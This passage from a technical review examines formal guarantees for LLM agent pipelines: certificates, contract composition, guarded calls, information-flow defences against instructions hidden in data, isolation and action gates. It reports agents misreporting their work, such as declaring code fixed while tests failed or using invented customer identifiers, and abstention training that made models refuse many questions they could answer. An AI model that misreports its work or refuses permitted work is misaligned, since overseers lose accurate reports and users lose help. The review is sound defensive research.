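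Their demonstration with a medication knowledge base instead uses the method to find errors in rules that people wrote. The knowledge base had 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some rules were deliberately wrong, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The system inferred 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 contradictions, most of them between an inferred statement and the model's refutation of it. For 25 opioids, for example, a rule implied that the drug was not addictive and the model refuted this. The system could still reason about everything else.

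This is a promising way to find bad rules, because each contradiction points to a particular conclusion that a pharmacist can check. However, Allen and colleagues do not report how many wrong conclusions GPT-4o failed to refute. They also defer a comparison with classical reasoners, which could test the premises for consistency and remove the conflicting ones.

### Naming the dependence on the model

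Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, keeps classical logic and draws a trust boundary between the learned components and the formal ones. Language models produce structured data, such as a list of claims with scores, and Lean checks calculations on that data. The certificate is valid if Lean's kernel accepts it and its axiom list contains only the three permitted axioms and the assumptions the certificate declares. An auditor can check this without access to the models.

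Koomullil sorts these assumptions into four tiers:

- Lean's three permitted axioms.
- Standard theorems that the project has not yet connected to Lean's mathematical library.
- Cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint.
- Oracle assumptions, which state that a learned component's or a person's judgements of a certain kind are correct.

More formalisation could remove the theorems in the second tier, and Koomullil expects the same of the third. The five oracle assumptions would remain, because no proof can show that a model has read a sentence correctly. They cover scores for whether a text supports a claim, the splitting of an answer into claims, judgements about whether a rewording keeps the meaning, confidence in each step of an argument, and the independence of repeated samples. For each, Koomullil specifies the evidence a user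 should keep. Support scores, for example, need a test set from the same subject area and a comparison with expert labels, repeated every month and whenever the model or the documents change.

The certificate for checking an answer against documents uses the first two of these assumptions. A model splits the answer into claims and gives each a weight. A model then scores how strongly the documents support and contradict each claim. Two thresholds sort the claims into supported, contradicted, contested (both) and unknown (neither). The system releases the answer only if the supported claims make up a large enough share of the total weight and the contradicted and contested claims make up a small enough share.

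In an invented medical example, an answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported |
| Recommended drug | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported |
| Dose frequency | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported |
| Allergies allow the drug | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown |

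The supported claims have 6 of the 8 units of weight, or 75%, and the contradicted claim has 1.5, or about 19%. A system that allows at most 5% contradicted weight would block this answer, but one that measured only support might release it.

Koomullil's "emission gate" lemma states that if the certificate marks an answer as released, the share of contradicted and contested claims is within the limit. The proof takes one step because the certificate defines "released" by that condition. It does not use the oracle assumptions, which only connect the scores to the documents. As Koomullil acknowledges, the lemma therefore does not show that a supported claim is true, that the documents are accurate, or that splitting the answer into claims kept every important one.

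The four categories resemble Belnap's four truth values, but here they are labels in a data file. Lean receives only the fact that the allergy claim has a certain label, much as "A says s" records a statement without asserting it. It never receives both "the allergy claim is true" and "the allergy claim is false" as axioms, which would let it prove anything. The architecture also includes a stability theorem for chains of components and a check on agents' actions.

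### The HotpotQA pilot

Koomullil tested the document check on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers, and one claim in each of 300 answers was changed to contradict the passages. A panel of three models judged by majority vote that 264 of the changes were real contradictions. The system blocked all 264. It also blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers (95% interval 3.4% to 9.9%).

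A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It used the same kind of contradiction scores but ignored support, and blocked any answer with a strongly contradicted claim. This caught 97.7% of the contradictions and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the unaltered answers. The full system caught six more contradictions and blocked about four more good answers. Both did far better than measuring the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the whole answer and each passage. That method had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch every contradiction. Most of the benefit came from asking a capable model whether the passages contradict the claim. The Lean proof ensures that the system applies its thresholds correctly, which is useful for an audit but does not detect any contradictions.

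The 100% and 6.4% are probably optimistic. GPT-5 made the alterations, was part of the panel that selected them and supplied the scores, so the test favoured contradictions that GPT-5 could recognise. The 6.4% comes from the most lenient support threshold that Koomullil tried on the same data. At the threshold labelled as registered in the main results, the system blocked 22.7% of good answers.

Koomullil, the paper's only author, who works at Ascendr, also rewrote three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. One had predicted that the embedding method would never catch more than 30% of contradictions, but it could catch all of them. Another required a lead of 60 percentage points, which is impossible when both methods reach 100%. The third used a measure of agreement that breaks down when judges are almost unanimous. All six hypotheses passed in the final run. The paper documents these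 changes, and the reasons are sensible, but the pilot is exploratory and someone else needs to repeat it on new data.

### What a reader of the certificate learns

Suppose each design produces a certificate that Ben cannot read payroll. With Allen and colleagues' method, the reader can see that the conclusion depends on auditor(ben), and that the model refuted this statement and could not verify it. The reader could also see if the pair had been a glut. But the record doesn't show how often clean pairs are wrong, and a reader who knows only that the system is "sound and complete" may assume that clean pairs are never wrong.

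With Koomullil's method, the axiom list shows that the guarantee depends on a model's support scores. The reader then knows which test results to ask for. But the list looks the same whether the certificate depends on two scores or two hundred, so the reader has to search the data for the judgement about Ben.

The payroll agent would do better to make each judgement a separate premise of the theorem, as in "if Ben is not an auditor and Carla is not an auditor, then neither can read payroll". A false premise then affects only the theorems that include it. Next to each premise, the agent should record the prompt, the contract's version, the model's version, both answers and the measured error rate for judgements of that kind.

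The choice of design depends on what happens to the result:

- If a database already holds the fact, ordinary code should read it and no model should judge it.
- If the aim is to find mistakes in a large collection of rules and people will review the findings, the paraconsistent method fits well, because it keeps working when there are many contradictions.
- If an action follows automatically, the agent should use a classical solver, admit only clean pairs as named premises and test whether the premises are satisfiable together.

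Leaving out a doubtful premise is safe in classical logic because it can only remove conclusions. But the company's directory program blocks x if it cannot derive auditor(x), so leaving out a premise can add a conclusion. If the agent leaves out auditor(ben) because the answers conflict, the program treats Ben as a non-auditor and blocks him. Any agent that uses negation as failure has to stop when a fact it needs is missing.

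### When to abstain

A builder might tell the model to abstain unless it is 90% sure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate alone therefore does not show that a model follows the stated threshold, though larger models may do better.

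The agent's code should therefore apply the threshold to a confidence score. A stricter threshold can then never let more answers through, but the score still needs calibration on similar questions. When Moon calibrated the score on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than offering the model the option to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar limit for a separate program that decides which answers to show. The program answered more questions with fewer errors on one dataset, but this did not show that it abstains reliably across datasets.

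Training a model to abstain may mainly make it more cautious. *DeclineCraft* (2026) evaluated models trained this way and found that they abstained better but attempted fewer questions, with no improvement in the trade-off between the two. After training, one 7-billion-parameter model answered 24.5% of the questions correctly, down from 57.9%. Its accuracy on the questions it still attempted was about the same as before.

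The agent should also abstain when the source document contradicts itself, but a model might not report a contradiction unless asked. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, inserted contradictions into tax cases, such as a statement that a couple files jointly in a case where they file separately. The four models that calculated tax most accurately gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of these cases, with no warning. When given a separate prompt only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Abstaining whenever this check flagged a contradiction reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most about 5 percentage points. The payroll agent should run such a check on each contract before asking about its contents, though the check would still miss some contradictions.

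The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a false premise costs C and asking a person costs D, the agent should accept a premise only when its probability p of being right satisfies (1 − p)C < D, which means p > 1 − D/C. Suppose exposing the payroll database would cost the company $100,000 and a colleague's time to read Ben's contract costs $50. The model's answer would then need to be more than 99.95% likely to be right. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the company would need about 6,000 test judgements without an error. Unless the company has thousands of contracts to check, it's cheaper to have the colleague read them.

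## Combining guarantees along a chain of components

Even if a colleague reads every employment contract and confirms who is an auditor, the payroll agent's decision still passes through several components. A language model translates the handbook into clauses, a solver decides them, a checker approves the certificate and a program lifts the block. Each component may have its own guarantee, but the manager needs a guarantee that covers the whole chain.

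### Contracts and the composition rule

In program verification, a contract for a component pairs an assumption A about its input with a guarantee G that relates its output to that input. The component satisfies the contract if G(x, y) holds for every input x that meets the assumption and every output y that the component can produce from x. If the input breaks the assumption, the contract allows any output.

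Suppose one component turns x into y and satisfies the contract (A₁, G₁), and the next turns y into z and satisfies (A₂, G₂). Their guarantees combine if a link condition also holds:

for all x and y, if A₁(x) and G₁(x, y), then A₂(y).

The proof follows a value through the chain:

1. Take any x for which A₁(x) holds. Whatever y the first component produces, G₁(x, y) holds.
2. By the link condition, A₂(y) holds.
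3. Whatever z the next component produces from y, G₂(y, z) therefore holds.

The chain thus satisfies a contract with assumption A₁ and guarantee "there is some y for which G₁(x, y) and G₂(y, z) hold". Repeating the argument extends the result to longer chains, but the result applies only to runs in which every component finishes.

For the payroll agent, suppose the translator guarantees that its clauses have a model whenever some contractor could read payroll, and the checker guarantees that it approves a certificate only when the clauses have no model. Then if the checker approves, no contractor can read payroll.

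### How composition fails

The link condition fails when a guarantee is weaker than the assumption it has to support. For example, a translator might guarantee only that the clause file is well-formed, while the program that lifts the block assumes that the file is faithful. Both components can then satisfy their contracts and still let a contractor read everyone's salary.

Circular assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose the directory contains only valid roles as long as the agent writes only valid roles, and the agent writes only valid roles as long as the directory contains only valid ones. If the directory starts with an invalid role and the agent copies it, neither component has broken its contract. The designer can fix this by ordering the assumptions in time. If the directory starts out valid and each write depends only on the state before it, induction shows that the directory stays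 valid.

Shared state also breaks the proof, because the proof treats y as a fixed value. If y is a database entry, another program may change it after one component writes it and before the next reads it. Two purchasing agents could each confirm that €2,000 remains in a common budget and then each spend €1,500.

The link condition can also look trivial but be false because the two sides define a word differently. The personnel system may count everyone who sends invoices as a contractor, while the access system counts only accounts with an expiry date. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a similar failure in payments. A gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter looks up the merchant's bank account. If the adapter substitutes an attacker's account and signs the result, the signature is valid and the operation is still a payment, but neither fact shows that the account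 belongs to the merchant. *CONTINUITY* therefore requires a signed record from a trusted directory for every such change, so the directory must then be trusted too.

All of these failures can occur between ordinary programs. A learned component adds another problem, because nobody can prove a contract about what its output means. The designer can instead assume the contract, measure how often it holds, enforce a checkable part of it with other code, or look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model.

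### Assuming the contract

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean to check agent workflows, which are written plans that divide a task into steps. Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, which a language model derives from the step's instructions. Lean then checks whether earlier steps establish everything that later steps need. The check relies on an assumption called LLMExec:

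for every step v and state Π that satisfies the precondition of v, there exists a state Π′ = LLM(v, Π) that satisfies the postcondition of v.

Wang and colleagues explain that this means the step *can* produce a suitable state. But the composition rule requires every possible output of the step to be suitable. Under LLMExec, chaining the steps proves only that a fully successful run is possible. If each of ten steps independently gives a suitable output half the time, LLMExec is true, but only about 1 run in 1,000 succeeds at every step. After one unsuitable output, the next step's precondition may fail, and LLMExec then no longer applies to the rest of the run.

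If LLM(v, Π) meant the one output that the model actually returns, the formula would be much stronger, and it would be false for any model that ever fails a step. The weaker reading fits the experiments better because they used a temperature of 1.0, at which the same prompt can produce different outputs. LLMExec is therefore weaker than an oracle assumption, which asserts that the model's judgements are correct.

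The check is still useful for finding flaws in a plan. In one coding workflow, the step that verified a repair needed details from an earlier step but had no access to the conversation. In a workflow for multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option after seeing its judgements of the previous ones, although the specification required independent judgements.

To test whether such flaws matter, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three that passed the check and three that failed it, then had five other models run them. On 50 hard programming problems, the models solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones, a difference of 14.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 19.6). On 100 questions about AI papers, they scored 36.6% with the passing workflows and 27.5% with the failing ones.

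With three workflows in each group, a single unusually bad one could account for much of the difference. The passing workflows for programming also tended to have better retry loops, which would help with or without a formal check. These workflows still failed on about 42% of the problems, either because some output did not satisfy its postcondition or because the postconditions were too weak to ensure a correct solution.

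Lean4Agent also examines what happened in a particular run. Lean checks the conditions it can compute, Python programs check others, such as whether a web address responds, and a language model judges the rest. In one failed repair, this analysis located the step that had declared the code fixed while tests were still failing. A tool named LeanEvolve uses such findings to rewrite the workflow and retry the problem, which solved another 7.5% of the programming problems. The second attempt also had the test results, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the formal analysis. On 20 questions about papers, all answered incorrectly on the first attempt, rewriting with the analysis solved about seven percentage points more than rewriting without it.

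An auditor who sees a "verified workflow" should ask whether the postconditions were checked on that run, which ones Lean evaluated and which a language model judged, and whether a person has reviewed the postconditions themselves.

### Measuring how often the contract holds

A builder can instead test the model and state a contract that holds with some probability. In a position paper from May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for agents that act in the physical world. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Three layers check the task:

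- The user layer compares the plan with the request and the rules before the robot observes anything.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary, because the information for the three checks becomes available at different times. This is a good argument for checking at three times but a weaker one for using three separate components, since one program could run all the checks. Bensalem and colleagues would still count that program as three layers.

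For any chain of components, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related. Suppose the payroll agent's translation fails with probability 0.05, its solver step with probability 0.01 and the wording of its answer with probability 0.02. The sum is 0.08, so the chain succeeds with probability at least 0.92. If the failures are independent, the chain's success probability is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.9217. The chain's success probability can't exceed 0.95, which it reaches if the other failures occur only when the translation fails too.

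The assumption that links fail independently is doubtful because the same model may translate the question and word the answer, and a confusing question can cause mistakes in both. Whether failures are independent hardly affects the overall reliability of a chain of three reliable links, but it matters more in longer chains. If 20 links each fail 5% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 36% if failures are independent and 95% if they overlap completely, while the union bound guarantees nothing.

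The builder can avoid assuming independence by measuring each link only on cases where the earlier links succeeded. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given 1) × P(3 succeeds, given 1 and 2).

If 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02 are failure rates of this conditional kind, the product 0.9217 is exact.

Bensalem and colleagues give the union bound, the chain rule, and a third bound that is wrong as printed. The third bound takes the union bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose three layers always fail at the same moment, with probability 0.05. The union bound gives 0.85 and the three pairs add 0.15, so the lower bound becomes 1, but the true probability that all three layers work is 0.95. The formula leaves out the case where all three fail. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs always gives a valid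 bound, which is 0.95 in this example.

All these calculations assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs. Suppose the translation fails on 2% of simple questions and 32% of complicated ones. If a tenth of the test questions are complicated, the measured failure rate is 5%. If staff later take their simple questions elsewhere, so that half of the questions reaching the agent are complicated, the rate rises to 17% even though the model hasn't changed. The union bound for the chain then drops from 0.92 to 0.80. A new filter earlier in the chain can have the same effect, because it changes which cases get through.

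Bensalem and colleagues list further obstacles to measuring the rates. Each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones, so a thousand steps don't count as a thousand independent tests. Uncertainty also accumulates. If each of three rates has a 95% confidence limit, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence that all three limits are right. The paper doesn't test the architecture on a real agent, and its numerical example uses illustrative estimates.

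An auditor of a probabilistic contract needs the test inputs, the model version, the condition under which each rate was measured, and a recent comparison of the test inputs with live inputs.

### How much drift a chain tolerates

A small departure from the test conditions need not void a guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by a proportionate amount. Koomullil's architecture for certified pipelines includes a stability theorem that puts a number on the permitted violation. It uses two quantities for each layer:

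- The margin m is how far the layer's input can shift before its decision may change.
- The gain L is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a shift in its input.

If the chain's input shifts by r, the input to layer i shifts by at most r multiplied by the gains of all earlier layers. Every decision therefore stays the same as long as r is below the stability budget:

budget = the minimum over i of mᵢ / (L₁ × … × Lᵢ₋₁).

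If three layers have margins 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the first two have gains 2 and 1.5, the first layer tolerates an input shift of 0.3. The second tolerates a shift of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 in the first layer's input, and the third tolerates 0.9 / (2 × 1.5) = 0.3. The budget is the smallest of these, 0.25. Doubling the first layer's margin would not change the budget, but raising the second layer's margin to 0.6 would raise it to 0.3.

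The theorem requires a gain that holds for every pair of inputs within range. Testing many pairs finds only the largest gain among them, so a budget based on tests may be too generous. Text is a bigger problem because the size of an edit doesn't show how much the answer should change. Adding "not" to a question should reverse the answer, while rewording the whole question without changing its meaning should have no effect. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable measure of distance between meanings. The budget is therefore more useful for components that pass numbers to each other, such as a support score and the threshold that follows it, than for a handbook and its translation.

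### Enforcing the contract on every output

Ordinary code can check each output before the next component receives it. *SEVerA* (2026) presents a system that writes agents as programs and wraps every call to a language model in such a check. An anonymous draft from March 2026, *VeriSEA*, describes the wrapper, called a formally guarded generative model. For each call, a planning model writes an assumption, a guarantee and a fallback program that doesn't use the learned component. The wrapper then works as follows:

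1. It builds the prompt and asks the model for an output.
2. If the output passes a check of the guarantee, the wrapper returns it.
3. Otherwise, it asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, it runs the fallback and returns that result.

Before the agent runs, a program verifier proves that the fallback always finishes and satisfies the guarantee. The wrapper's output then satisfies the guarantee for every input that meets the assumption, because each output has either passed the check in step 2 or come from the verified fallback in step 4. This proof holds for any model parameters, so further training can't break the guarantee.

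The composition rule now involves no probabilities. In one of the draft's examples, an agent must find a function f that fits some data and satisfies two conditions for x ≥ 0: f(x) is at least x^0.8 when x ≤ 1 and at least √x when x ≥ 1. The agent makes two guarded calls to get a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, then returns a·x^d. If a model returns a number outside its range, the fallback moves it to the nearest end. The verifier can prove both conditions from the two ranges alone. It rejects the candidate a·x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, because both could be 0.

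This method enforces only what a program can check. For example, a guarded call that adds annotations to a program guarantees that the result can be parsed and that the original code is unchanged. Its fallback returns the original program, which satisfies the guarantee but adds no annotations. In the draft's experiments, no agent violated its constraints, as the theorem requires, but this doesn't measure how useful the agents were. On a benchmark of programs that need annotations, the verifier accepted the versions produced by the draft's agents in 97.0% of cases, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative.

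The payroll company could guard its translator with a guarantee that the clause file is well formed, uses only approved variables and has satisfiable premises. The fallback would return "no translation", and the next program would have to accept this as valid input and leave the block in place. The guarantee can't include faithfulness to the handbook, because no program can test that.

An auditor should check what each guarantee leaves out and how often the fallback runs. The proof also assumes that the library functions match their descriptions and that the stated facts about them are true. *VeriSEA* verifies neither assumption, so both belong to the trusted base.

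### Retrying until a verifier accepts

With a sound check, extra attempts can't make a guarded call return an output that breaks its guarantee. Many agents instead retry against a less reliable check, such as a set of tests or another language model. With these checks, as with machine-written proofs, the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows as the task gets harder. This happens even if the verifier accepts every good attempt and wrongly accepts only 1% of bad ones.

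If 5% of attempts are good, 100,000 attempts contain 5,000 good ones, all of which the verifier accepts. It also accepts 1% of the 95,000 bad ones, or 950, so 16% of the 5,950 accepted answers are wrong. On a harder task where only 0.1% of attempts are good, the verifier accepts 100 good attempts and 999 bad ones, so 91% of the accepted answers are wrong.

The agent will not notice the difference. On the harder task, it would need 1,000 attempts on average to find a good answer, but the verifier accepts something after about 91. Allowing more retries raises the chance of getting an accepted answer but doesn't make that answer more trustworthy. A verifier that accepted only 0.01% of bad attempts would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong on the harder task to about 9%.

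The 4/δ bound limits the average number of attempts such a loop needs when it has four stages, for example writing code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants that a proof needs and running a solver. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever happened before, the process takes at most 4/δ attempts on average, because each of the four stages takes at most 1/δ on average. With δ = 0.5, the process needs at most eight attempts on average.

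The bound assumes that the agent repeats only the current stage after a failure. If the agent instead returns to the first stage after every failure, and each of the four stages succeeds half the time, the average rises from 8 attempts to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30.

The assumption of a constant success rate is harder to defend. Suppose a model succeeds at a stage 50% of the time on half of its tasks and 1% of the time on the others. Its average success rate on a first attempt is 25.5%, so a builder using this as δ would expect about four attempts per stage. The true average is (2 + 100) / 2 = 51 attempts. After five failures, there is a 97% chance that the task is a hard one, and the next attempt succeeds only about 2.6% of the time. If the model can never complete the stage on some tasks, no positive δ exists and the expected number of attempts is infinite.

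Earlier attempts also affect later ones. An error message may help the model, but a wrong approach left in the conversation may lead it to repeat the mistake. A builder should therefore limit the number of attempts, measure success separately for each kind of task and each attempt number, and decide in advance what the agent does when it reaches the limit.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

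Some guarantees hold however the model behaves. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret or both. A result inherits the labels of everything that influenced it, and so does the conversation with the model. If the payroll agent reads an email from outside the company, the model's next reply counts as untrusted. If the tool that lifts blocks accepts only trusted requests, a request based on that reply stops the program. A program can also read the email in a separate copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so the main conversation stays trusted.

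The main theorem is a slightly weaker form of noninterference. It compares two starting points that differ only in data hidden from an observer. Ideally, the results visible to the observer would have the same probabilities in both cases. Because hidden data may affect whether a program finishes, LLMbda guarantees only that the two sets of probabilities are compatible, which means that some third set, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome.

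For example, suppose one starting point leads to "yes" with probability 0.6, the other leads to "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3, and otherwise the program never finishes. These probabilities are compatible because the first starting point's 0.6 for "yes" and the second's 0.3 for "no" add up to 0.9, which is less than 1. If one led to "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other to "no" with probability 0.9, the total would be 1.8, which the theorem rules out. For programs that always finish, compatibility means that both starting points lead to each answer with the same probability.

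The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that run code written by the model. It assumes that the model's replies are random, with probabilities that depend only on the conversation. A provider that carried information from one conversation into another would break this assumption. The replies need not be true or well meant. Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, and also proved that the interpreter that runs the agents matches the mathematical definition.

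Their criticism of CaMeL, an earlier defence of the same kind, shows how easily such a guarantee can fail at a component's boundary. CaMeL tracks the flow of information inside its interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop around the interpreter retries failed attempts without tracking anything. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can make the loop repeat can extract the whole secret this way.

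Strict labels would prevent many useful tasks, such as paying a friend whose bank details are on a website. LLMbda therefore has an "endorse" command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets. But endorsement gives up part of the protection against untrusted instructions, so an auditor has to read every use of the command. The auditor must also check the labels programmers give each data source and the requirements they place on each tool.

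Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The agent's code could endorse data, so the theorem doesn't rule out such attacks. Without attacks, the agent completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies switched on and 66.7% with them off. These percentages come from 16 tasks with three runs each, so their margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

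Noninterference doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. If the payroll agent mistranslates a trusted handbook, the clauses will be wrong even though every label is correct.

### Isolating the agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes a way to hold an agent to an agreement without trusting it. Its contracts are commercial agreements between two parties, with terms stated as formal conditions. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent works inside the Airlock, a program that holds the passport and payment credentials and checks a proof before carrying out each action.

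Those proofs rely on a formal model of what each tool can do. But an agent might interfere while a tool is running, for instance by deleting messages from a mailbox the tool is reading. The model would then have to include everything any agent could do, and no action would be provably safe.

The isolation lemma removes this difficulty. Let E(i, s, s′) mean that a tool with input i, starting in state s, can reach state s′ while no part of the agent is running. Let E^α(i, s, s′) mean the same when agent α is present. If the agent can affect the system only through requests that the Airlock carries out, then for every agent α:

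E^α(i, s, s′) implies E(i, s, s′).

Under isolation, what happens during a tool call depends only on the current state of the world, the tool and its fixed input. Any sequence of events that occurs with the agent present could therefore also occur without it. Engineers can study each tool once, with no agent running, and their results hold for every agent, including a malicious one.

The main theorem combines this lemma with six other premises. If all seven are true, then for every agent and every sequence of requests, the agreed safety condition holds in the real world from the start of the agreement until it closes.

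| Premise | What an auditor must check |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only statements that hold under the agreed definitions and axioms. |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes every state the tool can reach, even halfway through a call. |
| Start and control | The Airlock starts only in a state that meets the terms, and keeps to them between the agent's calls. |
| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof covers, at most once and before the proof expires. |
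| Fidelity | The Airlock's records remain true of the world. For example, the register lists every payment instruction sent. |
| Adequacy | Whenever the records meet the terms, the world meets the safety condition. |
| Isolation | The agent has no other route to the network, files, memory or credentials that the system protects. |

Several of the premises concern banks, hotels and software that the parties don't control, though none concerns the agent's intentions or abilities. The parties must also decide whether the safety condition covers what they care about. For example, a language model may supply the hotel ratings, which count as correct because both sides agreed to accept them. The theorem then guarantees that the recorded rating is at least 7, but the hotel may still be unpleasant.

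Ciliberto and colleagues also prove a composition theorem for tools. Suppose engineers have established coverage and fidelity separately for a payment module and a booking module. Both properties hold for the combination if running either module changes the other only in ways that the other's model already allows. This condition covers shared state. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is in progress, so the payment module's model must include what can happen while the module is idle.

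Combining modules can also change what a record means. Suppose the travel agent adds a register of completed purchases. After a cancellation, an entry that means "the hotel issued a confirmation" is still true, but one that means "the room is reserved" becomes false, even though the register hasn't changed. The theorem therefore requires a new proof for every new kind of record.

The proofs exist in Lean, but Ciliberto and colleagues report no test of how well agents work under these conditions. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, so this safety requirement may leave many tasks unfinished.

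### Chains that mix these methods

A real chain will probably combine several of these methods, and its guarantee takes the form of the weakest one. If every link has a guarantee that holds for all outputs, so does the chain. If one link has only a measured success rate, the chain's guarantee becomes a probability, and if one relies on LLMExec, the guarantee is only that the chain can succeed.

Suppose the payroll company has measured a 5% failure rate for its translator, a verified checker checks the solver's answer, and fixed code puts the result into words and lifts the block. If the trusted base is sound, the company can claim a 95% success rate for the chain. A second verified checker wouldn't raise that figure, but having someone review the translation could.

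## Checking an action before it is carried out

The payroll agent has a reviewed translation and an approved certificate, and it proposes to lift the block. The certificate doesn't show whether it is safe to make this change now, on this server.

### From a proposal to a permission change

A gate is a program that sits between the agent and the company's systems and decides which actions go through. It can handle the change in five steps:

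1. Require a typed form. The agent fills in a fixed template, such as remove_rule(rule: "block-17", requested_by: "manager-4"). The gate rejects anything that doesn't fit the template and ignores any explanation the agent adds.
2. Read the current state. The gate fetches the rules and the directory itself, with their version numbers.
3. Check the precondition, which must be true before the action. Here, the certificate must cover the current rules without the block, the manager must have authority over the server, and contractors must be allowed to see everything else on it.
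4. Execute exactly the action from step 3, with the same values.
5. Check the postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The block is gone, every other rule is unchanged, and a contractor's test account can't open the payroll database.

Koomullil expresses this pattern in Lean. The language model proposes an action and its arguments, and a small program checks both conditions and runs the action. A certificate for several actions also requires each one to start in the state where the previous one ended. The proof that every step of such a run meets its conditions uses no axioms, but Koomullil notes that it doesn't show that people wrote the right conditions.

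The gate can evaluate the typed form. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes templates that reject any call that needs a capability not on a published list. The method assumes that every call passes through the gate, which is similar to the isolation premise in Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem.

### When the state changes or the record is false

Suppose the gate reads the directory at 10:00:00 and finds no contractor with the audit role. A second later, the personnel department gives Ben, a contractor, that role. At 10:00:02 the gate lifts the block, even though the precondition it checked is no longer true.

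Running the steps faster makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is better to make the change conditional, as in "lift block-17 if the rules and the directory still have the versions I read". The database must compare the versions and make the change as a single operation. If either version has changed, the gate returns to step 2. Locking the directory during all five steps also works, but it delays anyone else who needs to edit it. Neither remedy helps if Ben gets the role an hour later, so the company should also send role changes through a gate.

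A postcondition check can only detect irreversible harm after it has happened. Here, the check might catch the mistake and the gate could then restore the block, but Ben may already have read the salaries.

A false record is worse because every step can succeed. If Ana became a contractor last week and the directory still lists her as permanent staff, the gate's logic will be valid but its premise will be false. Only a second source, such as her contract, can reveal the error.

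Agents can also supply false data themselves. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on customer-service tasks. In most of its retail runs, GPT-OSS-20B used invented data, such as customer identifiers it had never looked up. Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code should accept an identifier only if an earlier lookup returned it.

### Consistent with the rules, or proved safe

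A gate can check a precondition with either of two solver queries about the safety rules. Let K be the known facts, A the effect of the action, and R the rules.

- Consistency test: can K, A and R all be true together? The gate allows the action if the solver returns "satisfiable".
- Entailment test: does R follow from K and A? The gate gives the solver K, A and ¬R, and allows the action if it returns "unsatisfiable".

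Suppose the manager wants to lift the block for Ben alone, and the company has a rule that no contractor with the audit role may reach the server. Let c mean that Ben is a contractor, a that he holds the audit role, and s that he can reach the server. The gate has data showing that c is true, but a is unknown because the service that stores roles is down. The action would make s true.

For the consistency test, the clauses are c, s and ¬c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬s. Setting a to false satisfies all three, so the gate allows the action. For the entailment test, the gate replaces the rule with its negation, which requires c, a and s all to be true. The solver again returns "satisfiable", with a true. The rule therefore doesn't follow from c and s, and the gate blocks the action.

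| What the gate knows | Consistency test | Entailment test |
|---|---|---|
| Ben does not hold the audit role | Allow | Allow |
| Ben holds the audit role | Block | Block |
| Nothing about Ben's role | Allow | Block |

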